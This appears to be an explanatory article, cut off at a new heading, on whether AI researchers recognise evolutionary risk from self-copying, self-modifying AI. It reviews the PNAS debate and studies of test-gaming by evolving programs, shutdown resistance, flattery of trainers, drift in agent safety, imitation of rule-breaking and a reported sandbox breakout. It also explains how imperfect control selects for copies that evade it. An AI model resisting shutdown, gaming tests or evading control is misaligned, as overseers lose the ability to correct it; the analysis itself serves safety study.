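# Do most AI researchers recognise the evolutionary risks of self-modifying AI?

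## What are evolutionary risks from AI, and who says researchers overlook them?

Evolutionary risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the danger that natural selection among AI systems favours traits that harm people, such as resistance to shutdown. Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. It does not require genes or living things, and scholars have long applied it to languages, technologies and cultures. A smaller group of biologists, philosophers and AI researchers now applies it to AI systems, which people and programs can easily copy, alter and reuse.

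In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels described the evolutionary risks of AI in *Evolvable AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, evolvable AI means AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The three argue that people who debate AI safety have underrated this possibility. No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers at large about evolutionary risk by name.

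### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023) applied to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential copying). Biologists call the rate of spread "fitness", so even a useless or dangerous variant is fit if it leaves more copies. The same three conditions appear in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where competition between developers determines which characteristics become common.

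An AI system is made of parts that can change separately, so the conditions for evolution could hold in several of them at once. Much of the current concern is about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Part | What it is | How a variant arises | Why it might spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training sets and that fix how the model responds | A new training run, or a merger of two models | Developers build the next version on the best performer |
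| Fine-tune or adapter | Further training, or a small add-on set of weights, that fits a model to a task | Users train on their own data | Other users download the popular ones |
| Prompt | Written instructions that the model receives before it starts work | A person or another model rewrites the text | Teams reuse the wording that scores well |
| Memory | Notes that an agent saves and reads again later | The agent adds a note after a task | New agents start from a successful agent's notes |
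| Tools and code | Programs that the agent calls, or that run the agent | The agent writes or edits a program | Other agents import it |

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn a similar list into a test for regulators. The test covers whether a deployment can start new instances by itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist, how variants arise, what pressures select among them, and what access the system has to browsers, cloud services or robots. They summarise it as "Can this system become a lineage?" They point to Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one unbroken run. This provides variation and persistence, but a single run lacks the population that selection requires.

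Inheritance is the condition that least obviously applies to AI, since a new model has no parents in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks replies that it is enough for one version to resemble the next. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. This standard is so loose that nearly any technology with successive versions meets it. Hendrycks's own example is the web browser, which "evolved" from Mosaic to Chrome as users dropped some designs and rivals imitated others. Meeting Lewontin's conditions shows that selection can operate, but not how strongly it operates or which traits it favours.

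AI could inherit acquired traits in ways that animals do not. A blacksmith's children are not born with strong arms, but an agent that learns a trick can pass it on by writing it into a shared memory file. Variation also need not be random. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS article, says an AI system might incorporate useful code it finds on the internet instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages.

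Commentators disagree about whether today's systems already meet the conditions for evolution. According to Open Forum, they do, because people copy models, the models vary, and developers reuse the variants that perform well. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write more cautiously that evolvable AI "may soon emerge". Most of the disagreement comes from how strictly each defines evolution. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they consider it a poor example of Darwinian evolution because people with foresight choose which variants to keep.

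### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose that a company runs many copies of an agent, and that 1% of them carry one changed line in their instructions. Copies with that line leave 10% more copies in each round than the others do. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the standard rule for the effect of selection on a variant's share:

new share = old share × fitness of the variant ÷ mean fitness of the population

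Give ordinary copies a fitness of 1 and the variant a fitness of 1.1. If the variant's share is p, mean fitness is 1 + 0.1p, and so

new p = 1.1p ÷ (1 + 0.1p)

The first round lifts the share from 1% to about 1.1%, which nobody would notice. The pattern is easier to see in the odds, meaning the number of variant copies divided by the number of ordinary ones. The odds start at 1 to 99. Mean fitness affects both groups alike and cancels out of the ratio, so each round multiplies the odds by exactly 1.1:

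odds after n rounds = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

The variant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. It makes up only 9% after 24 rounds, but 91% after 72 and 99% after 96.

The number of rounds depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, the variant would need about 462 rounds to reach half the population, and with 50% it would need 11. As Hendrycks stresses, evolution proceeds by generations, so the time it takes depends on how long each round lasts. At one round per release, 48 monthly releases take four years, while 48 daily updates take seven weeks.

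The arithmetic is the same whether the changed line makes the agent more accurate, which benefits users, or harder to switch off. If copies persist because they are harder to switch off, their share grows along the same curve, even if nobody wanted it to. This is the core of the worry about evolutionary risk, but the arithmetic alone cannot show that the risk is large, because that depends on which traits raise the rate of copying in practice.

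Harris also derives the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes in a population. The change equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change between parent and offspring. The example above assumes perfect inheritance, so the second term is zero. Inheritance becomes imperfect if developers find the changed line and delete it from some of the variant's new copies in each round. While the variant is rare, its share then grows by a factor of roughly 1.1 × (1 − the fraction cleaned), which falls below 1 once developers clean more than one copy in eleven. A modest, steady effort would be enough to stop this variant, provided that developers could recognise it and it did not become better at hiding.

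### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry sort possible futures by who controls selection. In a breeder scenario, AI evolves, but people set the selection criteria and decide which systems to copy. In an ecosystem scenario, AI evolves in an open environment where whatever spreads best persists, whether or not anyone wants it. Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction, between domestication and going feral.

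Breeding is already routine in computing. Since the 1960s, programmers have used genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a solution and keep the best. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* takes more recent examples from the PNAS article. Two of them, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, improve a language model's instructions through repeated variation and selection. Another, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

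The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a changed version and tests the result. It is more likely to pick agents that score well. Because the agents' task is writing code, an improvement can also make them better at producing the next improvement, so the machine is a self-modifying system (one that changes its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights) as well as an evolving population. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such techniques as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees because human designers chose the tests, a collection of software bugs to fix and a set of coding challenges. On the definitions above, he is right about the system as its designers run it, because they set the criteria and control the copying.

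The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. It was a pool of short computer programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote no measure of success into it, but parasites still evolved. These programs saved resources by dropping their copying instructions and using their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded the groups that had begun to cooperate. Nothing escaped, because the pool ran in a sealed environment. An ecosystem scenario is therefore open in the sense that no person decides which programs reproduce, and it can exist in a laboratory without endangering anyone.

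Many cases fall between these examples, because people can keep control of one part of evolution while losing control of another. In Avida, a later platform of the same kind as Tierra, programs copied themselves but earned rewards for logic tasks that the researchers had chosen. In Harris's model, humans act as selectors by deciding how much computing power each AI's descendants receive, but the AIs design those descendants, so humans do not control the supply of variants. Researchers disagree about how to classify publicly downloadable models, which thousands of users alter and share without any central plan. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", whereas Boudry calls it breeding by many breeders, as with medieval crops.

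The distinction also clarifies an older argument about whether computers can evolve. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a reviewer recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The reviewer's answer was that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention. That condition is too strict for natural selection, because dogs and wheat evolved while people controlled their reproduction. The condition fits the ecosystem scenario much better, and all the parties to the PNAS debate consider that scenario the most dangerous.

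### Two neighbouring ideas

Researchers often discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. If this process became self-sustaining and very fast, it would produce an intelligence explosion. This doesn't require selection, because one system could rewrite its own code repeatedly with no rivals and no population. Harris's paper includes this case, with a program that designs one successor, which designs one successor, and so on. Since there is never more than one variant, selection cannot act, and fitness can change in any way, including falling steadily to zero.

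Selection can also occur without self-improvement, as it did with browsers, none of which designed its own replacement. The two processes combine when AI systems produce many different successors and only some of those receive computing power. Harris expects a form of evolution to emerge as recursive self-improvement becomes widespread, and the Darwin Gödel Machine already combines the two on a small scale. But a researcher may have thought hard about an intelligence explosion and never about some systems being copied more than others, so their opinion about the first is weak evidence of an opinion about the second.

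Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The thesis concerns what a capable agent would work out for itself, so it applies even to a lone system on its first day of operation, provided the system pursues goals and can reason about obstacles. Selection, by contrast, requires no reasoning. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for the PNAS article, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself because variants that manipulated their hosts spread.

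Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim that evolvable AI could pose risks well before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across all cognitive tasks. The 2021 article *Robot Evolution* contains a similar, earlier warning about physical robots, which might need only animal-level intelligence to do serious harm, especially if many of them cooperated.

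Writers blend the two arguments. In his case about natural selection, Hendrycks predicts that many AI agents will develop self-preservation "since their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function", which is an instrumental convergence argument. Both mechanisms could produce an AI system that resists shutdown, so a researcher who expects such systems may have either mechanism in mind, or neither.

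### The claim of neglect

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in their abstract that the possibility of evolvable AI "has been underappreciated in debates on AI safety and existential risk". Existential risk here means a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Their claim covers only participants in these debates, who they say have underappreciated the possibility that evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends. The abstract gives no figure for the share of AI researchers who overlook such risks.

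In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry writes that "surprisingly little attention" goes to natural selection in the debate about catastrophic AI risk, where most commentators rely on instrumental convergence instead. He calls this strange, because selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures. His claim carries some weight because he gains little from it, since he thinks that companies currently breed AI for docility and that the PNAS paper overstates how near the danger is. But he too is describing the risk debate, and he gives an experienced reader's impression of it without a survey or a count of papers.

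Some evidence suggests that AI researchers have not overlooked these risks. According to the commentary in Open Forum, AI pioneers and present-day experts on AI risk "have long recognised" the dangers of uncontrolled Darwinian evolution. Boudry and Friederich open their own paper with a quotation from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that if people programmed AGI incorrectly, natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first. If the reviewer's memory is accurate, Minsky and McCarthy were arguing decades ago about computers evolving past humans. Hendrycks, whose 2023 paper Boudry calls seminal, works professionally on AI safety. These cases show that some AI researchers have come across the argument, but they don't show how common this is, since nearly all the others may never have discussed it.

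The disagreement is partly about what counts as recognising an evolutionary risk. According to the commentary, a fear of self-replicating AI is an evolutionary fear even when nobody mentions evolution. If so, recognition is widespread and the charge of neglect amounts to a complaint about vocabulary. But understanding the mechanism affects which safeguards people accept. Someone who simply fears that an AI system will escape may be satisfied with a barrier that stops most attempts, without asking what becomes of the systems that get past it. If, as the PNAS paper warns, imperfect control favours precisely the traits that defeat control, that person has missed a substantial part of the argument.

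Those who write about existential risk are a small, self-selected group, and most AI researchers work on other problems. The debate could ignore evolution even if thousands of researchers would accept the point when asked, or discuss it at length while most researchers never read about it. So the complaint by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, even if correct, does not establish that most AI researchers fail to recognise the risk. Other critics complain instead that talk of extreme AI risks already draws too much attention away from the harms that present systems cause.

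### What it would mean to recognise the risk

Saying that a researcher "recognises" evolutionary risk could mean that she has come across the argument, accepts it, gives it priority over other concerns, or acts on it.

Whether researchers have heard the argument is the simplest of these to test. A survey could describe selection among AI systems in two sentences and ask respondents whether they had heard of the idea. Without one, the available evidence is indirect: interviews about what researchers have read, or the number of papers at the main machine-learning conferences that mention the topic. Counting papers is a poor substitute for asking, because people read and hear about many things they never write about.

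Measuring acceptance needs more care because the argument has separate steps. A researcher may agree that AI systems could come under selection but deny that selection would favour harmful traits, which is roughly Boudry's view of AI under present conditions. A useful survey would ask about each step separately. General questions about human extinction or loss of control do not show whether respondents accept this argument. Someone who gives a high probability of catastrophe may be thinking of terrorists with AI-designed weapons, while a respondent who accepts all the evolutionary reasoning may still give a low probability because they trust people to keep control of how AI systems are copied.

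A researcher could find the argument sound and still give evolutionary risk a lower priority than fraud, surveillance, unemployment or war, either because those harms seem nearer or because she expects other people to deal with evolution. Having respondents rank several risks would reveal this. If they are asked only about evolutionary risk, they can easily call it important without comparing it with anything else.

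Evidence of action would include research on selection among agents, records of which model or prompt descends from which, limits on self-copying, and support for rules like those Rana and Singh propose. But motives are hard to infer from actions. A company that forbids its agents to copy themselves onto outside servers lowers evolutionary risk, though its engineers may be thinking only of computer security. A researcher who is convinced of the danger may have no authority over deployment and no record of action. The four kinds of recognition can occur in almost any combination, so a finding about one supports conclusions about the others only with further evidence.

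## Would evolving AI systems be dangerous?

The claim that AI researchers underestimate evolutionary risk depends on how strong the argument for that risk is. Hendrycks gave the fullest version of the argument in 2023, claiming that competition between developers would produce selfish AI systems and that these would harm people. His critics mostly accept that AI systems can evolve, but they dispute who does the selecting and how close people are to losing control of the selection.

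### From competition to selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Companies and armed forces want the most effective agents available, and those that hold back lose ground to rivals. He imagines firms that give their agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign. A careful firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to do better, and other firms will copy it. Competitive pressure also weakens oversight, because once an agent has worked for a year without needing correction, paying people to check it looks wasteful.

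He thinks that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later deep-learning systems perform better and do more, but nobody can inspect their reasoning in the same way. Large language models then turned out to have abilities, some of them dangerous, that their developers had not planned. This history shows that developers will give up a safety property for performance. It is weaker evidence of selfishness in AI systems, because a system can be hard to understand without resisting its owners.

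Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. In his AI example, a company uses two systems, one that is easy to switch off and another so entangled in its daily work that removing it would be costly. The company is more likely to remove the first, so the second persists.

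Since nature is also full of cooperation, Hendrycks asks whether the mechanisms behind it would protect people. One is reciprocity, which works while each side has something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and he expects AI systems far more capable than people to gain just as little from us. Another is kin selection, in which a gene spreads by making its carriers help relatives who are likely to carry it too. Biologists express the condition as Hamilton's rule:

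relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours giving up one offspring to help a sibling only if the sibling gains more than two. The relatedness between an AI system and a person is close to zero, so even a large benefit to the person would not outweigh a modest loss to the system. Two copies of the same system have a relatedness close to one, so the rule predicts that they would favour each other. Hendrycks also considers whether intelligent systems might become moral on their own. That would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the systems act on them. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three.

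When people decide which AI systems to copy, a system spreads by helping them, but these arguments assume that helping people makes it less likely to spread. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is broad enough to cover systems that spread by being helpful. His examples include an AI system so charming that its users would protest at losing it, and one that takes over a job without any notion of the workers it displaces. With so broad a definition, it follows almost automatically that selection produces selfishness, so the argument depends mainly on whether selfishness leads to harm.

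His argument for that step relies on intelligence. Gorillas and tigers are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on human decisions. A capable agent could plan around the people trying to contain it, which radiation from a damaged reactor does not do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes a route to harm that requires no superior intelligence, in which an efficient self-replicator eventually diverts some of the resources that AI systems share with people and that people need to live. This assumes that the replicator keeps growing until resources run short and that nobody can stop it earlier.

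Hendrycks qualifies his argument in an appendix, noting that selfishness in the evolutionary sense does not always involve self-preservation or a search for power. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but its death helps relatives that carry the same genes. Elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. Whether an evolved system will resist being switched off therefore depends on what gets systems copied in the environment where they evolve.

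### The case for domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to argue that AI systems evolve, but predicts what they will be like from examples of blind selection, where nobody chooses. Dogs also meet the minimal definition, but people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and meekness spread.

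Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, running from paradigm cases to marginal ones. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but have no source of variation. Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the paradigm cases on several of these dimensions.

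| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Perhaps copying errors, but probably deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many sources, including competitors' systems |
| Selection | Blind | Guided by people with foresight |

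They consider foresight in selection the most important of these. GPT-5 came from people deciding what to build and release, not from GPT-4 copying itself in the wild and competing with other language models. They expect a system that shows signs of deceit or hunger for power to leave fewer successors as long as people keep making these decisions. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Their reply therefore covers dangers that arise against the breeders' wishes, but not those that breeders create on purpose.

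Hendrycks anticipated the objection and argues that people who compete have less choice than they appear to have. If a company must adopt the most competitive system or lose its customers, then competition is making the selection, and he concludes that nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete hard, yet flying became much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators impose it. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, although its early critics had expected competition to erode standards.

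These cases refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. Whether AI will follow them depends partly on whether customers can see the harmful trait. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a company may not notice that its agent has become difficult to remove, or may not mind while the agent is useful. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences, that AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list its likely failures as they can a reactor's, and that its workings are opaque even to its developers. To the second, they reply that breeders were just as ignorant of genetics for a long time, although they concede that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when it produced poisonous potato varieties.

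Darwin described "unconscious selection", a middle case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich mention it only in passing, but it may be the closest match to much AI development. Users who keep an agent because it is useful also keep its other traits. If the useful agents happen to be the hardest to remove, that trait will spread without anyone choosing it.

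A system that understands how people test it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich find this argument nearly circular, since a system that hides selfish motives must already have them. They add that a Darwinian version would require deception to increase gradually over many generations while the designers failed to respond effectively. The requirement of many generations is reasonable, but the charge of circularity is weaker because selection can begin from accidental differences. If some versions happen to behave better in tests than in use, testing will preserve those versions whether or not they have motives.

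The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich agree that if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed over many generations, they might well seek dominance and resist being switched off, with grave consequences for human societies. They also cannot rule out an accidental release or a rogue actor deliberately setting up such a contest. But they doubt that highly intelligent systems would submit to blind selection for long, since they could plan their own successors.

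### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Farmers breed cows for milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Boudry quotes the warning in their PNAS paper that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". They argue that breeding made animals easier to control, whereas breeding AI systems for intelligence would make them better at deceiving people and escaping.

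Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, far beyond the best human players, without making them harder to control. The example shows that skill at a task does not bring a desire for dominance. But chess programs are a poor test of control, because no move in chess affects the programmer and the programs have no conception of what they are or how people trained them. In their paper, Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do have such a conception.

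The PNAS paper's argument also has a gap, because a system that is able to escape may not be inclined to. Developers select for obedience as well as intelligence, and Boudry observes that companies retrain models that misbehave. The danger depends on whether selection for real obedience keeps pace with the growing ability to seem obedient, which neither side measures.

The PNAS paper also points out that selection continues after a company releases its model. Platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and attackers will favour versions that are good at attacking. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. He says the harm is real but comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. The distinction makes little difference to the victims, but it matters for prediction because people select for many different purposes, whereas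 unsupervised replication rewards survival and copying in every lineage.

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the same journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluation of complex systems will be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will judge a system by its behaviour without understanding its inner workings. They may therefore miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

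An agent can pass thousands of tests and still fail often in use. If an agent fails seriously in 3 of every 10,000 tasks on average, it has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 independent trials without a serious failure (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

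Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders chose dogs by their looks and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. He is right that domestication does not require understanding the mechanism. But an error could do wider harm with AI, because a company may run a flawed model in many places at once, while a dog with a hidden flaw can bite only the people near it.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues write that deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing, in which people deceive. False eyes on a moth's wings help it spread its genes, whereas deceiving people doesn't affect whether a deployed model is copied in future. That may be true within a single conversation without being true across versions. Hendrycks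 points out that people who train AI systems reward answers they believe to be right, so a system can do well by telling them what they want to hear. If developers carry such a system's traits into the next version, successful flattery does affect what gets copied.

On how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They think this ability would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they don't regard it as a product of evolution.

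### What imperfect control selects for

The PNAS paper's most distinctive claim is that imperfect control of an evolving population favours the members that escape it. Widespread antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria, and trying to delete a runaway AI program might similarly encourage versions that are harder to delete.

Suppose that a program exists in a million copies, of which 1 in 1,000 carries a change that makes it harder to remove. Each cull spares 1% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the resistant ones. Every cull therefore multiplies the odds of resistant to ordinary copies by ten:

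odds after n culls = (1/999) × 10ⁿ

After three culls the odds are 1,000 to 999, so resistant copies make up just over half the survivors. If no copies multiply between culls, the number of copies looks much less alarming than that share.

| Stage | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one cull | 9,990 | 100 | 1% |
| After two culls | About 100 | 10 | 9% |
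| After three culls | About 1 | 1 | 50% |

Only two copies remain, and one of them is resistant. Resistance becomes dangerous only if the survivors multiply between culls. If they grow back to a million each time, the third cull leaves about 9,100 copies of each type. Most of the population is resistant after that, so later culls leave close to 100,000 survivors, compared with about 10,000 after the first.

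The outcome depends on how fast the copies regrow between culls. Ordinary copies keep up their numbers only if each survivor becomes 100 copies before the next cull, while each resistant survivor needs to become only 10. If growth between culls is less than tenfold, both types die out, even as the resistant share rises. If growth is between tenfold and a hundredfold, the ordinary copies disappear and the resistant ones increase, which is the outcome the PNAS paper warns about. A population that doubles every hour grows tenfold in about three hours and twenty minutes, so the defenders in this example would have to cull more often than that to eliminate both types.

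The PNAS paper calls for "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The arithmetic supports a weaker requirement, that people remove copies, including the most resistant ones, faster than they regrow. Health workers eradicated smallpox without a perfect vaccine, though, as Boudry notes, it is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated.

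The example depends on four assumptions. First, descendants must inherit the resistance. If each new generation went back to 1 resistant copy in 1,000, culling would cause no lasting shift. Second, resistance must not reduce the number of descendants a copy leaves. If each resistant survivor left only half as many descendants between culls as an ordinary one, the odds would rise fivefold from one cull to the next instead of tenfold, and the resistant type would need four culls to pass half instead of three. Third, the defenders must use the same method throughout, since a new method might remove both types equally well. Fourth, the population must be large, because if it started with only one resistant copy, the first cull would have a 90% chance of destroying it.

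Biology offers limited evidence about whether escape leads to spread. According to *From domination to partnership*, an article on engineered microbes, the best laboratory safeguards let about one cell in 100 billion escape, or about ten in a trillion. Yet in the few large field releases of engineered bacteria, the bacteria declined rapidly or merged into the local population, with no sign of runaway growth. They had to compete with wild microbes already adapted to the site, but a runaway AI program might face no such rivals. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that return to the wild, finds that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped for life outside captivity, but that some lineages survive there anyway.

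Boudry accepts that people would find AI systems very hard to eliminate once the systems reproduced freely, which he thinks will probably happen at some point. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the others. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This comparison supports his optimism only while AI systems depend on people as parasites depend on hosts. They do at present, because people run the power stations and data centres. Boudry acknowledges early humans as an exception, since they wiped out several species of large animals, but he thinks runaway AI systems would face more capable opponents than mammoths did.

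### Experiments with evolving programs and agents

The best evidence that selection can defeat the selector's intentions comes from simple digital organisms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2020) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs evolved in unexpected ways. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but they evolved to be tall and fall over instead.

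Charles Ofria tried to stop the self-copying programs on the Avida platform from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the inputs that the test environment always supplied, and to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some programs passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any program that was faster than its ancestors.

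This case involved selection in a population, with inheritance over many generations, under a breeder who could plan ahead. The programs had almost no intelligence and no selfish motives to hide, so the case also answers the objection that deceptive behaviour must begin with selfishness. But Lehman and colleagues collected striking anecdotes, which cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. The programs were also tiny, and Ofria eventually overcame the problem.

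Experiments on language-model agents are closer to current technology but further from Darwinian evolution. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren, Chen Qian and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow. They call changes that lead to harmful results "misevolution". In one test, after a coding agent accumulated a memory of its own earlier work, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

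This large loss of safety occurred without anyone attacking the agent. It was drift, a gradual change in one agent's behaviour, because no variants competed to leave more copies. Selection could follow if users started new agents from the memories of the most productive old ones. The experiment did not test whether users would do this, or whether the most productive memories are also the least safe.

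In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Siwei Han, Jiaqi Liu, Yaofeng Su and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to selection. They tested two openly available models of about eight billion parameters, small by current standards, in settings where breaking a rule could bring a higher reward. In one set of experiments, single agents learned from their own rewards and moved away from their trained behaviour, which is again drift. In the other, several agents could observe one another, and successful violations spread by imitation.

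When agents imitate success, their behaviours meet the conditions for selection, because strategies differ, agents copy them, and the successful ones spread. The agents themselves did not reproduce. The researchers also designed the settings so that violations could be rewarded, so the results show how quickly safe behaviour can erode under such rewards, but not how common such rewards are outside the laboratory.

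Readers have objected to Boudry's essay by citing an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to one reader, a system of agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated computing environment and kept up the attack over a weekend without human intervention, in ways that amounted to self-preservation and replication. If this is accurate, the incident weakens any assurance that developers keep their systems contained. But the account is not evidence of natural selection, because it describes a single episode and mentions no inherited differences that made some agents leave more copies than others.

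### What precaution can settle

Müller and colleagues, in their response to Boudry, invoke the precautionary principle as governments adopted it in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further and say that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, people must prepare for the worst outcome in that range.

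This is a rule for making decisions, and it cannot show that the dangerous outcome is likely. Boudry had said that the PNAS authors overstated how near the danger was, and how bad the outcome would be has no bearing on whether he is right. Their one piece of evidence about likelihood is that their intuition converges with that of Hendrycks, an expert on AI safety. Agreement among experts is some evidence, but it is weaker here than if they had reached the view separately, because the PNAS authors rely on Hendrycks's paper for part of their argument.

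Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm that caution can cause. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution kills people, and several governments suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. But he allows for a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes.

Some invented figures show where likelihood comes back in. A measure is worth its cost, on a simple calculation of expected loss, if

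reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the measure

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 trillion dollars. A safeguard that costs one billion pays for itself if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 1 in 100,000. A broad halt to AI development that costs ten trillion would have to lower it by more than 1 in 10. The two sides therefore need not agree on the probability to justify cheap safeguards. Whether expensive ones are justified depends on that probability, and the appeal to precaution does not resolve the disagreement about it.

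Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, one of the less burdensome measures because few people have a legitimate reason to release them. An AI researcher could share Boudry's low estimate of the danger and still support the ban, so one could not infer from her support how likely she thinks the danger is.

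## How worried are AI researchers about AI in general?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys give AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something about as bad, but few name such a disaster as their greatest worry. The survey questions are mostly about outcomes rather than mechanisms, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what researchers think about evolutionary risk.

### How likely researchers think a disaster is

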